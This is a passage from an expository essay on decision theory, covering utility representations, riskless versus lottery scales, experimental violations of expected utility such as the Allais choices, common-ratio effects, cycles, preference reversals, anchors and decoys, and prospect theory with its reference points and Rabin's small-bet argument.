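Constructivists hold that because all of these representations fit the same preferences, no further fact could make any of them wrong. They must then accept that the two travellers do not really differ, even if one packs an umbrella and says she expects rain while the other says she expects sunshine. A constructivist could count the packing and the statements as further choices, but would then have to explain why packing an umbrella is evidence of a belief about rain and not of a taste for carrying umbrellas.

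Realists hold that the travellers do differ, but that their bets fail to show it. Meacham and Weisberg point out that one could represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, though it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes swaps his beliefs and desires for those of his enemy Moriarty but keeps his old preferences. The theorem would still assign him the same probabilities and utilities. They argue that if we defined "utility" as whatever the theorem assigns, we would have little reason to care about it, since the word would no longer refer to what people want. Belief is also connected to perception, memory and emotion, which give realists other evidence. For instance, dry weather should surprise the second traveller more than the first.

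A realist still has to explain which differences between representations matter. Zynda suggested that only the features common to every representation are real. On this view, there are facts about which of two things a person thinks is more likely, but not about how much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that this loses too much. People decide almost immediately whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but they would take longer to decide whether to stake it on Bush or on Dick Cheney being one. The size of the difference in confidence helps to explain this, and an ordering doesn't include that information.

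*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* rejects Zynda's suggestion by comparing credence with length. We normally measure length on a scale where joining two rods adds their numbers. We could instead raise 10 to the power of each length in metres, giving a two-metre rod the number 100 and a three-metre rod 1,000. Joining the rods would then multiply their numbers, giving 100,000. Numbers add on only one of these scales, but nobody would conclude from this that lengths have only an order. On this view, two representations describe the same mind if a fixed rule converts the numbers in one into the numbers in the other, the rule for combining them is adjusted to match, and beliefs and utilities still vary independently.

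Zynda's example passes this test. So does the geometric mean, because the exponential function converts each value of u into a value of v. The second traveller's utilities fail it because a prize worth u(x) to the first traveller is worth 0.5u(x) to the second in the rain and 3u(x) when it is dry. No single function can convert u(x) into both values.

This seems the best available answer to the geometric mean, since it makes the spacing of the cities no more mysterious than the spacing of marks on a ruler. But it doesn't help someone who wants to learn people's utilities from their bets. If the realist is right about the two travellers, their utilities differ, and no bet on the weather will show the difference.

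### Strength of preference or attitude to risk

Even with fixed probabilities and the ordinary average, people disagree about what the traveller's utilities measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the spacing of the numbers to show the relative strength of her preferences. On this reading, she prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam three times as strongly as she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok. Harsanyi's later use of the theorem to combine people's utilities depends on such a reading.

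The idea that utility explains attitudes to risk is much older than the theorem. In *Decision Theory*, a chapter for the Oxford Handbook of Probability and Philosophy, Buchak recounts that Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer independently observed in the eighteenth century that the more money one has, the less satisfaction additional money brings. Bernoulli proposed maximising the expected logarithm of one's total wealth. Under this rule, someone with no other wealth would value an even chance of $50 or $150 at about $87, so she would prefer $100 for certain. Bernoulli's explanation is that going from $50 to $100 would bring her more satisfaction than going from $100 to $150.

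But perhaps each extra $50 would satisfy her equally and she just dislikes taking risks. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives her the same utility function either way, because it is based on her choices between lotteries, which are the same in both cases. In Broome's example of the hours of philosophy, the utility function curves only because the person is cautious.

To separate the two explanations, we need to measure strength of preference without using lotteries. Franz Alt published such a method in 1936, and Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet gave another set of axioms for one in 1955. The basic idea, which Pareto had considered, is to ask people to compare changes. We could ask the person with the gamble which sum would make a rise from $50 to that sum as big an improvement as a rise from that sum to $150. If she says $90, we place $90 halfway between $50 and $150 on the scale. We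 can then find the midpoint of each half, and so on.

Her answers must be consistent. If going from A to B is a bigger improvement than going from D to E, and going from B to C is a bigger improvement than going from E to F, then going from A to C must be a bigger improvement than going from D to F. If her answers meet conditions like this one, and there are enough intermediate options, they determine a scale that is unique up to positive affine transformation. The method requires people to make judgements that no simple choice reveals, so economists who accept only choices as evidence will reject it.

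Other riskless methods use choices but add an assumption about how utilities combine. Suppose the traveller is planning four holidays and ranks plans by their average utility. If she is indifferent between four trips to Bangkok and a plan with three trips to Cardiff and one to Amsterdam, Bangkok again has a utility of 0.75. But she might want variety, and then averaging would be the wrong rule. Another such method is to assume that utility is additive across goods.

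A riskless scale and a lottery scale must rank outcomes that are certain in the same order, so each scale is an increasing function of the other. The axioms for the two scales don't require that function to be a straight line. For example, the traveller could judge that Bangkok is exactly halfway between Amsterdam and Cardiff, but give up Bangkok only for a lottery with at least a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and Amsterdam otherwise. Her riskless scale for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff would then be 0, 0.5, 1, and her lottery scale would be 0, 0.75, 1. These judgments are consistent, and they show that she is cautious about satisfaction itself, in the way that other people are cautious about money.

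The two scales can also differ in the opposite direction. The consumer of apples and bread has an additive utility function, ln x + ln y, which puts four of each good halfway between one of each and sixteen of each. But she might rank lotteries over bundles by the expected value of √(xy), which orders the bundles the same way. The three bundles then have utilities of 1, 4 and 16, so four of each is a fifth of the way from one of each to sixteen of each. She would trade four of each for any lottery that gives her sixteen of each with a probability above 1/5 and one of each otherwise.

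To make the scales agree, we need a further principle connecting them. Under such a principle, for example, the traveller should prefer Bangkok to a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly when moving from Amsterdam to Bangkok is a bigger improvement than moving from Bangkok to Cardiff. One argument for this is that gains and losses average out over many gambles. If she faced the same lottery every year and cared about her total satisfaction, caution about any single year would probably reduce that total in the long run. The argument works well for small, frequent risks but poorly for a decision she will make only once.

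Another argument is that a dislike of risk is a dislike of something that happens to her, such as anxiety before the draw or disappointment after it, so we should include these feelings in the outcomes and count them as part of her satisfaction. That may be right for some people, but "Amsterdam after just missing Cardiff" is then a different outcome from "Amsterdam", and we can no longer use the ticket to work out where Bangkok stands between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Some people might also feel no anxiety and still prefer a guaranteed middling outcome. This preference is consistent with the four axioms, so I don't see how the principle could follow from them.

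Comparing the two scales is also difficult in practice because people may treat a stated probability as higher or lower than it is. If the traveller treats a 3/4 chance as 2/3, her indifference between Bangkok and the ticket puts Bangkok at about 0.67, not 0.75. An observer who missed this would overestimate the gap between her lottery scale and a riskless scale with Bangkok at 0.5, and would attribute all of it to caution.

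## Choices that no single utility function fits

So far the traveller has obeyed every axiom, and the question has been how many utility functions represent her preferences. Real people often make choices that no expected utility function represents, and sometimes choices that no utility function of any kind represents. A violation of independence rules out an expected utility function but can leave other utility functions possible, while a cycle rules out all of them. If a person's preference between two things changes with how an experimenter asks about them, or with what else is on offer, no function of the two things alone can represent it.

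### The Allais choices

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested a version of Allais's pair of choices in 1979. In *Anomalies in expected utility theory*, Collins explains it with a random draw of a number from 1 to 100. People choose between A and B, then between C and D.

| Number drawn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–66 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 | $0 |
| 67 | $0 | $2,400 | $0 | $2,400 |
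| 68–100 | $2,500 | $2,400 | $2,500 | $2,400 |

In the experiment, 82 per cent chose B over A and 83 per cent chose C over D. Suppose that somebody who made both choices maximises expected utility. Her choice of B means that

u(2400) > 0.33u(2500) + 0.66u(2400) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.66u(2400) from both sides gives

0.34u(2400) > 0.33u(2500) + 0.01u(0).

Her choice of C means that

0.33u(2500) + 0.67u(0) > 0.34u(2400) + 0.66u(0).

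Subtracting 0.66u(0) from both sides gives

0.33u(2500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.34u(2400),

which contradicts the second line. The argument assumes nothing about the three utilities, not even that more money is better, so no three numbers can satisfy both inequalities. A transformation cannot help, because it only replaces the three numbers with three others.

The table also shows how the choices violate independence. On numbers 1 to 66, A pays the same as B and C pays the same as D, so she has no reason there to prefer either option in a pair. On the other 34 numbers, A is identical to C and B to D.

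An ordinal function over the four lotteries still exists. For example, we could score each lottery by its average payout and add $50 if the payout is certain. B then scores 2,450 and A 2,409, while C scores 825 and D 816, which matches both choices. But these scores apply to whole lotteries, and we cannot get them by assigning a utility to each sum of money and averaging by probability.

Allais's other example is the common-ratio effect. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, 80 per cent of people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. But 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first pair with both chances of winning divided by four. If we set u(0) = 0, the first preference requires u(3000) > 0.8u(4000), and the second requires 0.25u(3000) < 0.2u(4000). Multiplying the second inequality by four gives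 u(3000) < 0.8u(4000), which contradicts the first.

### Preference or noise?

These results are common but not universal. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) reanalysed 143 experimental designs with 14,909 observations. They found the common-ratio effect in 59 per cent of the designs, no effect in 30 per cent and the reverse effect in 10 per cent. For the Allais choices, the figures across 81 designs were 47, 33 and 20 per cent. The common-ratio effect was more likely when the experimenter scaled the probabilities down greatly, when the smaller prize was close to the larger one, and when the stakes were large but hypothetical.

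Even where the common-ratio effect appears, it may not reflect anyone's preferences. People often answer the same question differently on different occasions. Suppose a woman maximises expected utility, with utilities of 0, 0.85 and 1 for $0, $3,000 and $4,000, but makes a random error whenever she compares two lotteries. The expected utility of a certain $3,000 is 0.05 higher than that of an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. When both probabilities are cut to a quarter, to 25 and 20 per cent, the difference is only 0.0125, so the same errors reverse her choice more often. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, she takes the certain $3,000 about 84 per cent of the time but the 25 per cent chance of $3,000 only 60 per cent of the time. She will then show the common-ratio effect in about 34 per cent of trials and the reverse in under 10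 per cent, although her preferences satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory.

To avoid this problem, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, asked 900 people for valuations. In our example, this would mean asking which certain sum is as good as an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, and which sum, received with a 25 per cent chance, is as good as a 20 per cent chance of $4,000. An expected utility maximiser would name the same sum both times, apart from errors. The valuations gave no evidence of a systematic preference for the common-ratio pattern, and the same participants' choices showed how noise could produce the pattern without such a preference.

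In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) object that valuations can be biased too. If a person's errors are in utility, converting them into dollars distorts her average valuation unless she is risk-neutral. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't obviously explain the missing effect. If a risk-averse person makes equally large errors in both tasks, the distortion raises her second valuation more than her first, which would look like a common-ratio effect.

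Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer to ask whether the majority switches. The woman in our example fairly often fails to choose the 25 per cent chance of $3,000, but she still chooses it more than half the time. By this stricter test, 41 per cent of the 143 designs show the common-ratio effect and 7 per cent show the reverse. Each appears in 10 per cent of the choice experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from the choice of prizes and probabilities. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a person who violates expected utility, and she switched in only 383 of 3,645 possible pairs of questions, because one option was too attractive in most pairs.

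The majority choice in a group can still switch from the safer lottery to the riskier one when every member's preferences fit expected utility. Suppose two thirds of the members prefer the safer lottery in both pairs. They always choose it when its payoff is certain, but only half the time when the probabilities are small and the difference between the lotteries is hard to see. If everyone else always chooses the riskier lottery, the safer one's share falls from two thirds to one third. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter needs repeated choices from the same person.

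In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make each choice 11 times and recorded how long every decision took. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better for them, so response times carry information about preferences that choices alone do not. The researchers inferred that a student preferred x to y only if, for every length of time, she had chosen x within that time at least as often as y. They prove that when this holds, every model in a large family gives x the higher utility if it fits the data, whatever distribution of noise it assumes.

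The condition identified the preference in almost 90 per cent of cases. When one option was a guaranteed sum, between 9 and 14 per cent of students preferred the riskier lottery, depending on the question. After the probabilities were scaled down, between 52 and 65 per cent did. The same method confirmed the Allais pattern in two of three sets of questions, though the shift was smaller. This is the best evidence that at least some people violate independence, because noise alone could not have produced the results under any model in the family.

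People's violations of independence do not all go in the same direction. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 2,102 people on 20 combinations of probabilities. Both of Allais's effects appeared near the classic values. The common-ratio effect disappeared when the probabilities were scaled down only slightly, and the common-consequence effect reversed when the larger prize was unlikely. A third pattern concerned mixtures. One set of questions used $27 for certain, a 90 per cent chance of $35, and a mixture that gives the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. Independence requires the mixture to rank between the other two, but in many such sets people were more willing to give up the certain sum for the mixture than for the risky lottery. The most common combination of the three patterns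 accounted for only 15 per cent of observations. A reversed effect also violates independence, so expected utility fits no better here, but no single correction to it would fit most people either.

### Cycles

Everyone in these experiments could still have had a ranking of lotteries. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to find people who had none. He made five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. At each step, the chance of winning rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents. He showed the chances as sectors of a disc, without numbers, so that neighbouring gambles were easy to tell apart by prize but hard by probability.

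Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles had similar probabilities of winning, but the gamble more likely to win when the probabilities were far apart. Such a person prefers each gamble to the next one, yet prefers the last to the first. This rule is similar to that of the traveller who ranked trips by sunshine and then by money. Rounding sunshine to the nearest minute gave her a utility function. If she instead ignores any difference of less than a minute between two trips, her preferences can form a cycle, because many small differences add up to a large one.

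Tversky tested 18 Harvard students, kept the eight who seemed most likely to follow this rule, and had them compare every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One student chose each gamble over the next between 75 and 85 per cent of the time, but chose the first over the last only 15 per cent of the time. Six of the eight had a cycle in their majority choices, and Tversky's test rejected transitivity for five. Another student described the rule almost exactly when interviewed. Asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he said he did not think so but was not sure.

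In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that cycles in majority choices do not show that anyone's preferences are intransitive. They imagine an adviser who always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to the room where she has just taught. She teaches in three different rooms, and over a term she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. These majority choices form a cycle, but on any given day she ranks the three places by distance, and that ranking is transitive.

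They therefore tested whether a person could have had some transitive ranking at every moment, with the ranking free to change between choices. This allows a lot, but not everything. If she chooses x over y 90 per cent of the time and y over z 90 per cent of the time, she must hold both preferences at least 80 per cent of the time, and so must choose x over z at least that often. In general,

P(x over z) ≥ P(x over y) + P(y over z) − 1.

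Tversky's first student violated this condition. He chose the first gamble over the fourth 45 per cent of the time and the fourth over the fifth 85 per cent of the time, so he should have chosen the first over the fifth at least 30 per cent of the time, but he did so only 15 per cent of the time. With 20 choices per pair, chance could easily have produced this violation. Regenwetter and colleagues found a statistically significant violation in only one of Tversky's eight students. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not selected in advance, adding two new sets of gambles. Only one student showed statistically significant violations, in two of the three sets, which is about what chance would produce. In simulations, their test detected about three quarters of randomly generated violations, so low statistical power is unlikely to explain the result.

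In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor report that early replications supported Tversky's findings but more recent research has cast doubt on them. In a related study, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that their response-time method reveals intransitive preferences between lotteries. So cycles probably occur, but Tversky's experiment is weak evidence for them, and they seem much rarer than violations of independence.

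Defending transitivity this way doesn't give people a single utility function. The adviser has three, one for each room. Since we know her ranking changes with the room, we could combine the three by including her location in the description of each option. Nobody knows what changed in Tversky's students between one choice and the next, and Regenwetter and colleagues represent each student by a probability distribution over rankings.

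### Choosing and pricing

Experimenters can measure preferences by asking people to choose or to name prices. The two methods should agree, but Braga notes in *Preference Reversal* (2003) that people quite often choose the gamble they value less highly. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this in 1971 with pairs of bets of roughly equal average value, one offering a high chance of a small prize and the other a low chance of a large prize. They asked 173 students to choose between the bets in each pair, and later to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

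The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the students had not taken hypothetical bets seriously, so in 1979 they ran the experiment with real money. One pair of bets offered a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise a loss of $1, or an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise a loss of $1.50. Paying people did not remove the reversals. Students who chose the safer bet priced the riskier one higher 70 per cent of the time with real money at stake, and 56 per cent of the time with hypothetical stakes. Those who chose the riskier bet reversed only 13 per cent of the time with real money and 11 per cent without it. Random errors should have produced reversals in both directions, so they cannot easily explain such a large difference.

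If a person's price for a bet is the sum she finds as good as the bet, then a reversal means that her preferences form a cycle. She prefers the safer bet to the riskier one, finds the riskier one as good as its price, prefers that price to the lower price of the safer bet, and finds the lower price as good as the safer bet. But her stated price may not be the sum she finds as good as the bet. To distinguish cycles from misstated prices, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) also had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum that lay between the two prices. Someone who prices the riskier bet at $6 but chooses $5 over it has overpriced the bet, judging by her own choice, and her choices need not form a cycle. Tversky and his colleagues attributed only about a tenth of reversals to intransitive choices. In most of the rest, people had overpriced the riskier bet in this way.

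Grether and Plott rewarded honest prices by buying a bet whenever a random offer exceeded the seller's price. In the late 1980s several economists pointed out that this method rewards honesty only if the seller satisfies independence, so someone who violates independence might appear to reverse her preferences without doing so. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman avoided this problem by using a different payment scheme, and still found the reversals.

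People also give different answers when asked in different ways. In *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, Mark Schneider and Mikhael Shor had people choose between common-ratio lotteries, price them and rate how happy they would be with each. The most common choices followed Allais's pattern, while the most common happiness ratings showed consistent risk aversion. Some kind of utility function may fit each set of answers, but no single function of the lotteries alone fits both.

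### Anchors and decoys

An irrelevant number can also change what people say a thing is worth. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing they might have to buy it. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

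Nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a fine bottle of wine than for an ordinary one. An economist who saw only one student's offers would find nothing wrong with them and could fit a utility function to them, but that function would have been different if the student's social security number had been different.

This result has replicated less well than preference reversals. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis used the same procedure in 2012 and found very weak effects on the prices of common goods and none on the prices of lotteries. A 2021 meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides still found a moderate average effect of anchors on prices. Anchors probably do affect valuations, but usually by much less than in the original experiment.

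A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one of the others, which makes that other option look better. Itamar Simonson and Tversky reported in 1992 that 36 per cent of people took an elegant pen when the alternative was $6. When a second group could also choose an unattractive pen, only 2 per cent took it, but 46 per cent took the elegant one. If everyone had a fixed ranking, adding an option could not make anyone more likely to choose the elegant pen. This remains true if each person's ranking varies at random, as in the model Regenwetter and colleagues used to defend transitivity, unless the new option changes how often each ranking occurs. However, with about 110 people in each group, a difference of ten percentage points could be due to chance.

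Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto first found the decoy effect in 1982, using several kinds of product described by numerical ratings. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that it mostly disappeared when people saw pictures of the options or tried them. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn found a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that decoys work only if people notice that the decoy is worse and have no strong preference to begin with.

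### Describing the outcomes more finely

One reply to all these findings is that the experimenters have described the options badly. Winning nothing in lottery A means missing a certain $2,400, which may be a much worse experience than winning nothing in lottery C. If we treat these as different outcomes, the contradiction disappears. Let r be the utility of winning nothing after turning down a certain sum. The two choices then require only that

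0.01r < 0.34u(2400) − 0.33u(2500) < 0.01u(0).

Suppose a man's utility is the number of dollars he wins. The middle term is then −9, so any r below −900 works. If r is −1,100, he also shows the common-ratio effect. He values the 80 per cent chance of $4,000 at 0.8 × 4,000 − 0.2 × 1,100 = 2,980, slightly less than a certain $3,000. When the probabilities are scaled down, he takes the 20 per cent chance of $4,000, as most people did.

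This explanation predicts that he would give up a certain $2,400 for a 99 per cent chance of $2,450, but not for a 99 per cent chance of $2,430. It also predicts that he would take a certain $16 over an 80 per cent chance of $21, as most of the Zurich students did with the same numbers in Swiss francs. But he would also take the $16 over an 80 per cent chance of $200, which is hard to believe. We could fix that by making his disappointment depend on the size of the sum he missed, but the formula would then rule out fewer choices.

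If we take this method to its limit, it removes every violation, just as splitting Amsterdam into two options removed the traveller's cycle. We can describe every option as "x, chosen from this menu, in answer to this question", and assign a utility of 1 to whatever the person picks and 0 to everything she turns down. A function built this way would fit equally well if she had chosen by tossing coins. It can't predict her choice from a new menu, because every outcome on that menu is new and has no utility assigned yet.

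Broome's limits on which differences may count are meant to prevent this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in the spirit of Larry Temkin's work, in which a buyer compares two cars by speed, another two by safety and another two by beauty. Temkin sees no reason why such preferences must be transitive. Broome would reply that if the comparison changes how the buyer perceives a car, the car's description should include that change, and if it doesn't, the car should be equally desirable whatever it is compared with.

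Broome's test works reasonably well for the Allais choices, because missing out on a guaranteed $2,400 is part of what happens to a person, and she may reasonably want to avoid it. The test can even account for some decoy effects, since a shopper may infer something about a pen's quality from an ugly one offered beside it. It is much harder to apply to pricing and anchoring, because a bet pays the same whether its owner chose it or put a price on it, and a keyboard works equally well whatever the last two digits of the buyer's social security number.

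## Prospect theory and the reference point

Psychologists have studied the difference between gains and losses more than any other difference between outcomes that Broome might allow. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) proposed that people value changes in their wealth, not their final wealth, and that they do not weight those changes by their plain probabilities. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised the theory into cumulative prospect theory, which is meant to describe how people choose, not to set a standard of rational choice.

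### The parts of the theory

According to prospect theory, a person chooses in two stages. She first frames the options by settling on a reference point, often what she has now, and seeing each outcome as a gain or loss relative to it. She then values each option and chooses the one she values most. The theory's formulas cover only the second stage, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that nobody had a formal theory of the first.

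If x is the change in money from the reference point, its value is

v(x) = x^0.88 if x is zero or more

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 if x is negative.

Because the exponent is below 1, each further dollar matters a little less than the one before. For gains, this is Bernoulli's idea, and it makes people cautious. For losses, it has the opposite effect, because the second $100 lost hurts less than the first. That is a reason to risk losing $200 on a coin toss rather than give up $100 for certain. The number 2.25 measures loss aversion, meaning that a loss of $100 counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of $100.

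A weighting function then replaces each probability p with

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c),

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

| Probability | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for a gain | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Weight for a loss | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

People give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. These parameters are medians across 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between lotteries and sure sums on a computer for a flat fee.

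Both versions of the theory value a lottery with one prize at w(p) × v(x), but they differ when there are several prizes. The 1979 version weighted each probability separately. Suppose we apply that rule to a lottery that pays $91, $92 and so on up to $100, each with a 10 per cent chance. The ten weights add up to 1.86, which makes it as valuable as about $194 for certain, although the lottery never pays more than $100. Kahneman and Tversky avoided such results by assuming that people discard obviously inferior options before they value the rest.

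The 1992 version needs no such assumption. It calculates a prize's weight by applying w to the chance of winning that prize or better, then subtracting w of the chance of winning something better. (For losses, the rule starts from the worst outcome instead.) Lottery A in the Allais choices gave a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 and a 66 per cent chance of $2,400. The larger prize therefore gets a weight of w(0.33), which is 0.33, and the smaller one gets w(0.99) − w(0.33), which is 0.58. The weights for a lottery without losses always add up to 1, including the weight on winning nothing, so the lottery's value cannot exceed that of its best prize.

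With the 1992 parameters, lottery A is worth 871 and the certain $2,400 in B is worth 943. In the other pair, C is worth 327 and D is worth 320. The theory therefore predicts that people will choose B over A and C over D, as most did. Raising a probability from 99 to 100 per cent adds 0.088 to its weight, while raising it from 33 to 34 per cent adds only 0.005. The same parameters also produce the common-ratio effect with Kahneman and Tversky's prizes of $3,000 and $4,000.

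The students' attitudes to risk followed a fourfold pattern. They valued a 5 per cent chance of winning $100 at $14, but a 95 per cent chance at only $78. They found a 5 per cent chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $8 for certain, and a 95 per cent chance as bad as losing $84. They therefore sought risk when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and avoided it in the other two cases. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the full pattern. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function cannot produce this pattern, because it implies risk aversion in all four cases.

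### Equal wealth, opposite choices

Expected utility theory doesn't require utility to depend on wealth, so someone could accept everything above about probabilities and still hope to find a single utility function of final outcomes, with a different rule for combining utilities and probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky's strongest evidence against this is a pair of problems they gave to two groups of people.

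In the first problem, you have been given 1,000 on top of whatever you own, and you choose between a sure gain of 500 and a 50 per cent chance of gaining another 1,000. In the second, you have been given 2,000, and you choose between a sure loss of 500 and a 50 per cent chance of losing 1,000. Of the people given the first problem, 84 per cent took the sure gain, while 69 per cent of those given the second took the gamble.

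In both problems, the sure option leaves you 1,500 richer than you began, and the gamble leaves you either 1,000 or 2,000 richer with equal chances. But under the 1992 parameters, the options have different values in the two problems.

| | Sure option | Gamble | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given 1,000 first | v(500) = 237 | 0.42 × v(1,000) = 184 | sure option |
| Given 2,000 first | v(−500) = −534 | 0.45 × v(−1,000) = −446 | gamble |

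These choices are harder to reconcile with a single utility function than the Allais choices were. We could still account for the Allais choices by assigning a score to each whole lottery, but that fails here. The two problems offer identical lotteries over final wealth, so any scoring of those lotteries must favour the same option both times.

The prediction depends on people treating the gift as already theirs. If they measured everything from their wealth before the gift, all the outcomes would be gains. The sure option would then be worth 624 and the gamble 591 in both problems, so people would choose the sure option both times.

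So prospect theory gives a person a function of changes rather than a single function of outcomes, and each reference point yields a different function of wealth. If W is her final wealth and r her reference point, the value of W is v(W − r). Ending up 1,500 richer is worth 237 to someone who already thinks of herself as 1,000 richer, and −534 to someone who already thinks of herself as 2,000 richer.

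The utility functions for different reference points all rank sums of money received for certain in the same order, because each ranks more above less. They differ in the spacing between sums, so they rank some lotteries differently. When options differ in more than one respect, even the order of options received for certain can change with the reference point. Suppose a traveller can choose between a sunny trip and a cheaper, cloudier one. If she has booked the sunny trip, she may refuse to swap because losing the sunshine counts roughly twice as much as an equal gain. If she has booked the cheaper trip, she may also refuse, because the extra cost is now the loss.

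We could restore a single function by including the reference point in the description of each outcome, as we could with the adviser and her three classrooms. This is much easier to defend than labelling every option with the menu it came from, because v applies to new menus and rules out many patterns of choice. But this function ranks pairs of an outcome and a reference point, so we can't use it to predict how a person would choose between the lotteries in the two problems until we specify the reference point.

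### What remains free once the reference point is known

An expected utility function can have any unit and any zero, but the value function must satisfy v(0) = 0, so only its unit is free. Choices depend on this requirement, unlike our decision to give Amsterdam a utility of 0, which was only a convention.

Under expected utility, adding the same number to every utility changes no choice, because probabilities add up to 1. In prospect theory, the weights in a lottery with both gains and losses come from two different weighting functions and need not add up to 1. For an even chance of a gain or a loss, they add up to about 0.87. Adding 10 to every value would therefore raise the value of a sure outcome by 10 but the value of this bet by only about 8.7, which could reverse the person's choice between them. Multiplying every value by the same positive number still changes no choice, because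 it scales all options in proportion.

Tversky and Kahneman prove in an appendix that, under their axioms, v is a ratio scale. Like length, it has a fixed zero, and we can change only the unit, as when we switch from metres to feet. A person's preferences therefore determine the ratios between values, such as whether a particular loss counts twice as much as a particular gain. Whether Cardiff has twice the utility of Bangkok, however, depends on where we put the zero of the utility scale.

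Estimating the value function is harder than the theorem suggests. The 1992 students valued an even chance of $100 at $36. A person might do this because her value function is a straight line and she gives a 50 per cent chance a weight of 0.36, or because she weights the chance at 0.5 and her value function is a power function with an exponent of 0.68. The published parameters combine a curved value function with probability weighting and give $37. An experimenter can separate these explanations only by varying both the prizes and the probabilities, and even then only imprecisely, because people's answers contain errors.

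The loss-aversion number can also depend on the currency unit. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in the working paper *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that this happens whenever the exponents for gains and losses differ. Suppose the exponents are 0.9 for gains and 0.8 for losses, and a loss of one dollar counts twice as much as a gain of one dollar. A loss of one cent then counts about 3.2 times as much as a gain of one cent, so an economist who records the same choices in cents reports a loss aversion of about 3.2 instead of 2. The 1992 medians don't have this problem because their exponents are equal.

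But the largest gap is the reference point. About three quarters of the estimates that Brown and colleagues collected set it at zero. Others used the status quo or the person's expectations. These may coincide in an experiment with small sums, but elsewhere they often don't. Kőszegi and Rabin have argued that people compare what they get with what they expected to get. On this view, a traveller who expected Cardiff and gets Bangkok has suffered a loss, while one who expected Amsterdam has made a gain, even if both were at home beforehand with the same amount of money.

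Prospect theory predicts much less if an observer may choose the reference point after seeing the choice. For example, a reference point of 1,000 can explain why someone takes a sure 1,500 over an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, and a reference point of 2,000 can explain why someone takes the gamble instead. Testing the theory requires independent evidence of the reference point, or a rule that fixes it in advance.

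### Small bets and the curvature of wealth

Many people turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that explaining this refusal by the curvature of a utility function of wealth, as Bernoulli would, has absurd consequences for larger bets.

Suppose a woman maximises the expected utility of her wealth W, the slope of her utility function never increases, and she would turn down this bet at any level of wealth. Since she turns it down, winning $110 can't add more utility than losing $100 takes away:

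u(W + 110) − u(W) ≤ u(W) − u(W − 100).

The left-hand side is at least 110 times the slope at W + 110, because the slope is lowest there. The right-hand side is at most 100 times the slope at W − 100, where it is highest. So the slope at W + 110 is at most 10/11 of the slope at W − 100. Every time her wealth rises by $210, an extra dollar becomes worth at least an eleventh less to her. After fifty such steps, when she is $10,500 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than 1 per cent of what it is worth now.

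This limits the utility she can gain, however much money she wins. If an extra dollar is now worth one unit, the next $210 are worth at most 210 units, the following $210 at most 10/11 of that, and so on, for a total of at most 2,310 units. Each $210 she loses, however, lowers her utility by at least a tenth more than the last. Eight such losses, or $1,680, lower it by more than 2,400 units. She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning a billion dollars. Rabin's own, tighter calculation reduces the loss to $1,000.

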